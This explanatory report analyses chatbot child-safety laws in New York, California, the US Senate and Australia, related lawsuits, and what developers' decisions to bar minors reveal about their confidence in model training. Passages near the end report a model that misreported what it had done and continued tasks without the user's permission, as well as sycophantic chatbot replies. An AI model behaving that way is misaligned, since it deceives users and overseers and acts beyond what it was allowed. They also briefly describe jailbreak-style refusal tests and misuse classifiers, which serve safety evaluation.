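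| California SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start July 1, 2027 | No, but a developer may exclude them | Time limits, memory off, fourteen behaviors to prevent | The same, if the developer doesn't determine ages |
| GUARD Act | Bill; a Senate committee has approved it | Yes, from AI companions | Fines for sexual content or for inducing self-harm | AI notice; no posing as a licensed professional |
| Australian codes | In force since March 2026 | Only from certain content | No sexual or self-harm content | None specific to companionship |

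### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on October 28, 2026. The law (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026) covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots. It exempts customer-service bots, systems businesses use internally, and research or technical tools that can't respond on other subjects.

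The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". The examples here are invented.

| The chatbot may not… | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | "I grew up in Ohio" |
| Imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure | "As your boyfriend, I'm worried" |
| Present replies as its own opinions or emotional appeals | "My favorite color is blue" |
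| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "You're the smartest person I've met" |
| Bring up the user's emotions unprompted | Asking about a breakup during math homework |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Recalling last week's panic attack |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | "It hurts when you log off" |
| Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies | None yet |
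| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Tips for hiding skipped meals |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Let's keep this between us" |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Holding back a helpline number to keep a user chatting |
| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct | Sexual role-play |

Some of these rules require far more than developers have achieved. In Common Sense Media's September tests, ChatGPT's teen version still named a favorite color, and starting in January, a reply like that could break New York law.

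Several categories are also vague. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Legislators had fixed one such problem by dropping a provision in the January draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), that would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me". But the final version prohibits flattery outright, while the draft prohibited it only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety.

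New York's memory rule could even weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's safety summaries, and possibly its parental alerts, draw on what a teenager said about her mental health in earlier conversations, and the rule has no exception for safety. The memory restriction in California's SB 1119 exempts information that a chatbot needs to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can issue regulations and could perhaps clarify this, but until then a cautious developer might switch off the summaries for the teenagers who need them most.

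### Users whose age nobody has checked

The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that most state laws on companion chatbots protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is a minor. New York instead lets an operator provide the features prohibited for minors only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an acceptable method to establish that they aren't. An adult whose age the operator hasn't checked therefore gets the same protection as a child.

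Until New York's detailed rules on age checks take effect, a method has to guard reasonably against circumvention and keep little data. An operator can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't need a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and must delete the data immediately after the check unless it is legally obliged to keep it. Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, keeps selfies and IDs for up to seven days, so it may have to change this practice in New York.

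A developer can comply by checking ages and offering the prohibited features only to adults, or by removing those features for everyone in the state without checking ages. It could also combine the two by giving everyone the restricted version until they prove they are adults. The law covers users who are physically in New York, including a user there whose VPN makes the chatbot's operator think she is in Ohio.

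Both options are lawful, but they suit different products. ChatGPT could stop flattering people and claiming opinions and still be useful to most adults. Character.AI couldn't remove characters that present themselves as human without removing most of what it offers. A law that allows either option will therefore tend to push companion services toward age checks, while general assistants will have more room to change their behavior. Either way, some harmless uses will disappear, such as a student debating a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln, because the character is supposedly human.

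### Why the penalties favor excluding minors

Only the state attorney general can enforce the New York law. The January draft would also have let injured people sue, and courts would have presumed that a chatbot that encouraged self-harm had contributed to it, but legislators removed both provisions. The attorney general can seek damages, repayment of profits, destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it, and up to $25,000 per violation.

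The text doesn't define what counts as one violation. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies to New York teenagers and 0.1% of those replies are flattering. If each flattering reply counted separately, the maximum penalty would be $25 million. An attorney general probably wouldn't seek that much for flattery, but a developer that still lets teenagers use its service can't guarantee that no reply will break the rule.

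A developer that excludes teenagers is legally safer. If a 15-year-old passes an acceptable age check as an adult, the developer has used a permitted method and doesn't know she is a minor, so it doesn't seem to break the law by treating her as an adult. The law thus allows for reasonable errors in checking ages but not in a model's replies. This gives developers a reason to exclude minors even though the law doesn't require it.

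That protection might end when the girl writes that she is 15. The law leaves unclear whether a developer has "actual knowledge" of something that only its model has processed. When ChatGPT correctly addressed Common Sense Media's testers as 13-year-olds but left their accounts in adult mode, OpenAI could have argued that no one at the company knew their ages, though a court may not find that very convincing.

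### California: from known minors to everyone

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on October 13, 2025, requires every companion chatbot to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users known to be minors, operators must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, the law firm O'Melveny explains.

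Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same year. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have prohibited offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of behavior such as encouraging self-harm. Almost any model has some chance of doing that, and Newsom objected that the bill could in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

The compromise was SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT advised him on how to do it. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

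The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lets operators either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, those protections turn off memory and push notifications and limit chatting to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings for a child. Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen chatbot behaviors, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

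If an operator protected everyone, the time limits would also apply to adults until it actually knew they were adults. Few companies will want to cut off a paying customer after two hours, so most will probably determine ages, which California makes easier than New York does. In California, operators start with an age signal from the device's operating system or app store, which usually depends on what the account holder entered during setup.

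For teenagers who keep access, however, California treats behavior fixes more favorably than New York does. It requires "reasonable measures," which a well-trained model could satisfy even if it sometimes fails. Penalties go up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and children who suffer actual harm can sue. An operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. That assessment could reveal whether a behavior fix has gotten worse because the company replaced its model.

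Even so, excluding children is cheaper, because an operator that does so avoids most of these duties, including the risk assessment. It mainly has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does this. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, including the small companion apps that recruited teenagers after Character.AI's ban, also don't need an independent audit before 2032.

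In the first half of 2027, California may require less for users known to be minors than it does today. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward these users, and because the deletion has no delayed date, it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California legislation. The main replacements don't start until July 1. The suicide protocol for all users remains.

### A federal ban and Australia's codes

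The GUARD Act would go furthest toward exclusion. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). It had not become law by the time New York acted, and another Senate committee has since advanced separate proposals on chatbots and addictive design. *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* (Law360) describes a coming conflict between those proposals and a package the House has already passed.

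The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would require companies to freeze every existing account with an AI companion until its owner proved they were an adult. A typed birthdate alone would not count as proof. Companies would also have to keep minors out and re-verify adults periodically, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation.

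But the ban depends on how a chatbot behaves. The bill defines an AI companion partly as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for example by persistently suggesting affection for the user. A company that trained its chatbot to stop doing this could argue that the chatbot was no longer an AI companion and that teenagers could keep using it. The definition also covers some interactions in which users disclose their emotions, so a general assistant that comforts a sad teenager might still qualify. Civil liberties and privacy groups have called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

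Australia's codes, in force since March 9, 2026, focus on content. Companion chatbots must keep minors from sexually explicit material and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and services that allow such material must use age checks. Companies that don't comply risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes are separate from Australia's under-16 social media rule and don't ban chatbots from offering companionship to a 15-year-old. A developer could therefore comply through good filters and training without addressing emotional dependence.

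### What a court can call a defect

Lawsuits can push developers further than these rules do, because a jury can find a product unsafe even if its developer broke no specific rule. Many families sue over *defective design*, meaning that a product is dangerous because of its design, even when it works as intended. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

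States apply different versions of this test. Florida's courts focus on whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, so proof of a safer alternative helps a plaintiff but isn't essential. In California, a plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

The best-known chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech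 protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

If other judges make the same distinction, plaintiffs will find it easier to challenge a missing age check than a particular bad reply, which looks more like expression. That would again push developers toward restricting access. But a family whose child got past an age check could still argue that a better-trained model was also a reasonable alternative, and could point to competitors' models that respond more safely to suicidal users.

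Emotional dependence is harder to fit into this test because no developer has shown that training prevents it. A plaintiff might propose removing open-ended chat as the safer alternative. The company could reply that removing it would create a different product, and courts sometimes reject alternatives for that reason. Limiting open-ended chat to adults is a stronger proposal because the product would stay the same for them.

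Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer-protection laws, and Florida has brought its own suit. A deception claim can rest on the difference between what a company promised and what its product did, and it doesn't require showing that a safer alternative existed. Advertising teen protections that don't switch on could therefore be riskier than advertising none.

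### Why a later fix usually can't prove an earlier defect

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, a plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence or a defect. A company therefore has little reason to worry that improving its chatbot will be treated as an admission of fault. The rule exists partly because companies might otherwise leave dangerous products alone, and partly because companies can improve products that weren't defective.

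Setzer died in February 2024, and Character.AI announced its ban in October 2025. If Garcia's case had gone to trial, her lawyers could not have used the ban to prove that the earlier app was defective. They could have used it for other purposes, such as showing that a ban was feasible if the company had denied that it was. The rule treats retraining a model the same way, so it doesn't favor removing access over fixing behavior, or the reverse.

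The rule has important limits. California's state courts don't apply their version of it to strict liability claims, in which a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in one of those courts, so improvements that OpenAI made after his death could become evidence. Most federal courts also allow evidence of safety measures taken by companies other than the defendant. A plaintiff can therefore use one developer's successful teen mode to help show what a rival could have done.

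The rule also doesn't protect a company that reverses a safety measure. Suppose Character.AI's buyer reopens chat to teenagers and one of them is hurt. The ban would predate the injury, so a jury could hear that the service had already operated with a safer design that the new owner abandoned. Lifting the ban would therefore be legally risky even if no statute requires it.

### Should the law keep minors out?

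James Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense Media, said in a statement published by the New York State Senate that "no one under 18 should use unsafe AI companion chatbots". His organization would keep minors off products that fail its tests, but it also supported New York's law, which lets minors stay if a developer removes the dangerous features. Its argument needs four premises:

1. Tests can show that a chatbot is unsafe for minors.
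2. Minors will keep being harmed by it until its developer fixes it.
3. Keeping them off it reduces harm overall.
4. The reduction is worth what minors and adults lose.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) mostly disputes the last two. It argues that bans and age checks are ineffective and cut children off from useful tools.

Few people dispute that tests can reveal sexual role-play or encouragement of self-harm. Tests for dependence are more contentious because people disagree about which friendly replies are harmful. A developer could reasonably accept exclusion for failing the tests on explicit harms but contest exclusion for failing the tests for dependence.

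ITIF can question how well age restrictions work by pointing to children who enter false birthdates or move to a worse service. Common Sense Media's best reply is that stronger checks stop more children and don't have to stop all of them. Nobody has measured the total effect, so neither side can settle the question yet.

Whether children lose useful tools depends on what a law bars them from using. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which comments on an earlier draft, the Business Council of New York State warned that if companies withdrew AI, students from poorer families who use it in place of a private tutor would suffer most. Supporters of the law can answer that a tutor doesn't need to flatter a child or pretend to be her boyfriend. That answer is good for homework but weaker for a teenager who uses a fictional character to practice telling someone about a panic attack, because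 the law prohibits the feature that helps her.

Age checks also burden adults. The Business Council objected that the New York bill would effectively put all users behind an age gate. Steyer's answer is age assurance that protects privacy, and New York's requirements that companies delete the data immediately and offer an option without ID are a serious attempt at it. Critics can reply that users have to trust companies to delete the data, and that some adults will give up a lawful conversation about their health or sexuality rather than prove who they are.

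Courts will probably have to decide how much of this the First Amendment allows. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, even though the checks burden adults, but the case concerned sexual material that states may lawfully keep from minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because states have no general power to restrict the ideas children encounter. Rules against sexual role-play are closer to the Texas law. New York's rule against chatbots offering opinions looks more like the California law, and if judges decide that a chatbot's replies are speech, it will probably be among the hardest parts of New York's law to defend.

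## What does the choice reveal about confidence in training?

When a company bars teenagers instead of fixing how its chatbot answers them, it is natural to infer that the company doesn't trust its training to make the product safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming this about OpenAI on October 14, 2025, when he said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about users' mental health. He said it could now safely relax most of the restrictions because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025).

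A company can trust its training and still remove access. A law may require it, as the GUARD Act would for AI companions, or the penalties for occasional bad replies may be too high, as they might be in New York. Removal also tends to be faster and cheaper than fixing behavior, and a well-publicized withdrawal may help the company's reputation. Or the company may think the product is wrong for some users however well the model behaves.

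### When a removal is informative

Suppose chatbots from 200 companies have harmed teenagers, and half of these companies have low confidence in their training while the other half have high confidence. If 80% of the low-confidence companies and 50% of the high-confidence ones remove access, there are 130 removals, 80 of them by low-confidence companies. Seeing a company remove access therefore raises the probability that its confidence is low from 50% to only about 62%.

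The general rule is

*odds after removal = odds before × P(removal | low confidence) / P(removal | high confidence)*

so a removal is informative only if low-confidence companies are more likely to do it than confident ones. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | Low-confidence companies that remove access | Confident companies that remove access | Probability of low confidence after a removal |
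|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Lawsuits push most companies to act | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| A law forces every company to act | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Removal is costly and nobody demands it | 60% | 10% | 86% |

Few real cases resemble the last row. Character.AI's ban, which it announced under legal pressure, is probably closer to the second.

A company's confidence in training also varies from one harm to another. For example, OpenAI may trust ChatGPT to refuse explicit role-play but not to notice an eating disorder.

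### OpenAI's adult mode

In the same October post, Altman said that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from around December. OpenAI had prohibited erotic uses of its models in 2021. Steven Adler, who led its product safety team at the time, described that decision in a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. A customer's role-playing game had been producing sexual fantasies, some about children, and sometimes the AI had started them. Adler writes that the main problem was how attached users became to chatbots, and that OpenAI lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely. The 2021 ban did reflect low confidence, which outsiders know because Adler explained it.

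Altman's announcement implied that OpenAI now had those tools. Adler doubted it. "Prove it," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. Later that month, OpenAI published figures on how much ChatGPT's replies to people in distress had improved. But it gave no earlier figures for how many users were in distress, and Adler objected that without them nobody could tell whether the situation had improved.

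In January 2026, OpenAI told its advisory council on well-being and AI that it intended to go ahead with ChatGPT's adult mode. The members unanimously objected, warning that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Engadget reported that OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely and said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date.

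By then, reporters had described several problems with the plan. Asking which of them would remain if OpenAI could identify every minor helps separate doubts about the age gate from doubts about the model.

| Problem | Would it remain with perfect age checks? | What the doubt concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The system classed about 12% of minors as adults | No | The age gate |
| The models also wrote illegal sexual scenarios | Yes | Training and filters |
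| Adults might become dependent on the chatbot | Yes | Training, or the product's purpose |
| Investors saw little to gain | Yes | Business |

The second problem is the clearest sign of low confidence in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content and that its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the training data included sexual material, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out.

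Dependence is harder to classify. Training might stop the chatbot from begging a user to stay, but the product is arguably working as intended if someone returns every night to an AI romantic partner.

OpenAI might have shelved adult mode that month for business reasons alone, even if the model had worked perfectly. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". It was also dropping other "side quests", including its video app Sora, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

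Outsiders would therefore have learned little from the decision alone. The leaked details suggest that OpenAI didn't trust its training and filters to allow legal erotica while blocking illegal scenarios. They don't show that it had lost confidence in its fixes for crisis conversations, on which Altman had based his announcement.

### The reasons companies give

Character.AI said it was banning teenagers from open-ended chat partly because regulators had asked about the content teenagers might encounter. It also wanted to set a precedent for putting teenagers' safety first, Nolan reported. The company worried that even perfect content controls might not be enough. Taken at face value, that is a doubt about the product's purpose, which better training wouldn't resolve.

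Character.AI was facing lawsuits, which gave it a reason not to say that its training had failed. Plaintiffs could have quoted such a statement, and the evidence rule that often keeps later safety changes out of a trial might not have covered it. The company would probably have avoided saying that it had little confidence in its training, even if that was true.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has required users of its Claude app to be at least 18 since the app launched in 2023. In December 2025 it explained that younger people face a greater risk of harm from conversations with chatbots. But it has let other companies offer its models to minors if they add safeguards such as age checks and content filters, so the rule can't mean that Anthropic considers its models unfit for every minor. The rule is also poor evidence of how well the models behave, since OpenAI admits teenagers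 even though a Claude model got the best overall score in Mpathic's suicide test.

A company's explanation is more informative when it reports a failure in its own model. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

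OpenAI seems to have made this decision on its own, and it gave up a launch to do so. This is strong evidence that the company had little confidence in how this model had turned out. It is weaker evidence of low confidence in OpenAI's training in general, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

### Anthropic's release pause

Anthropic has also held back models, but mainly because it doubted a different safeguard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its "misuse classifiers". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

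Misuse classifiers are system-level safeguards meant to detect attempts to use a model for harm such as cyberattacks, so the pause shows doubt about Anthropic's classifiers. It also implies that Anthropic doesn't expect training alone to make a model refuse every dangerous request, since weak classifiers would otherwise matter much less. But this reveals little, because hardly any developer relies on training alone.

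Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, partly to improve its alignment. This comes closer to admitting doubt about training, but he said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

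Reputation is another possible motive. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on November 19, and days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement.

The rise doesn't show that Anthropic acted for publicity, since Amodei calls the delays costly and the company couldn't have known how investors would react. But in the same essay, he writes that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals take an interest in those practices once they hear this. If restraint helps a company recruit staff and earn goodwill, the company has some reason to show restraint even if it trusts its training.

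### Does keeping access open show confidence?

In the example with 200 companies, 70 keep access open, and 50 of those are confident. Seeing a company keep access open would therefore raise the probability that it is confident from 50% to 71%. Seeing a company remove access would lower that probability by a smaller amount.

However, that example leaves out companies that never checked whether their training works. Suppose there are 100 confident companies, 100 worried ones and 100 that haven't tested their models, and that 50 of the confident, 20 of the worried and 90 of the untested companies keep access open. Learning that a company kept access open would then slightly lower the probability that it is confident, from 33% to 31% (50 of 160), and more than half of the companies that kept access open wouldn't have tested their models.

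OpenAI launched its sycophantic update in April 2025 without measuring sycophancy, although Adler says that the risk was well known and that a test costs less than $10 in computing.

Commercial pressure can also lead developers to keep access open or widen it. In *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested that OpenAI had seen strong demand for intimate chat. She said it might have promised erotica to keep its users and attract others from services like Replika. Altman had himself suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder.

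A company with little confidence in its training may also continue if it believes its rivals will. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

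OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a more careful version. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), technology columnist Mike Elgan calls the teen version an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and leaves adults with the harmful version for profit.

Elgan's criticism goes too far, because an adult can reasonably choose romantic fiction that OpenAI withholds from a 14-year-old. Elgan also assumes OpenAI can switch off harmful behavior at will, but Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's friend-like talk with teenagers hardly changed after the launch. The criticism is more convincing for protections that would take little away from adults, such as the rule against ChatGPT claiming to be conscious.

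OpenAI may sincerely believe that ChatGPT is safe enough for teenagers, but it could be wrong, so test results matter more to a parent than the company's confidence. Common Sense Media found that the teen version failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### Better evidence than the choice itself

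A published test can provide much more evidence about how well a model is trained than a decision to remove access can. Suppose a well-trained model has a 90% chance of passing a safety test and a badly trained one has a 20% chance. If the model is initially as likely to be well trained as badly trained, a pass raises the probability that it is well trained from 50% to 82%.

That assumes the company would also have published a failure. If it ran five independent tests and published only the best result, a badly trained model would have a 67% chance of passing at least one. A published pass would then raise the probability that the model was well trained to only about 60%. A company that wants outsiders to trust its results should therefore announce its tests in advance and publish all the results.

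Companies publish some failure rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts it considered high-risk, OpenAI also made Astra refuse a broader range of requests. OpenAI's training had improved considerably on this test, so tighter limits don't necessarily mean that training has gotten worse.

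Anthropic has published similar figures for a method in which Claude checks its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are useful, but they probably overstate how much misuse the method catches, because they leave out misuse that both methods missed. If Anthropic published comparable figures for the classifiers that are delaying its releases, outsiders could see how much those classifiers still have to improve.

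Adler wants companies to publish regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other kinds of safety data. Those reports would need to give failure rates with the filters on and off to show how much of the safety comes from training.

Outside testers can check such figures and look for problems the company didn't consider. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT as a customer, so it couldn't tell how much of the behavior it saw came from the model and how much from its safeguards. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop. Evaluators with that much access could tell the two apart and, if they are free to publish, report what they find.

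A company that removes access could also say what would have to change before it restored access. OpenAI said it would wait for research before deciding on adult mode, but didn't say which findings would be good enough. Anthropic's condition is more specific because it at least identifies the safeguard that has to improve.

A stronger condition would specify a harm, a test and a threshold. For example, Character.AI's new owner could promise not to readmit 16- and 17-year-olds to open-ended chat unless harmful replies occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 long crisis conversations. To be 95% sure of meeting that threshold, testers would need about 3,000 representative conversations with no failures. Such a promise would be evidence of confidence in training, because a company that trusted its training would be more willing to make it than one that didn't. For emotional dependence, the company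 would first need a test that clinicians and critics accept, and nobody has one yet.
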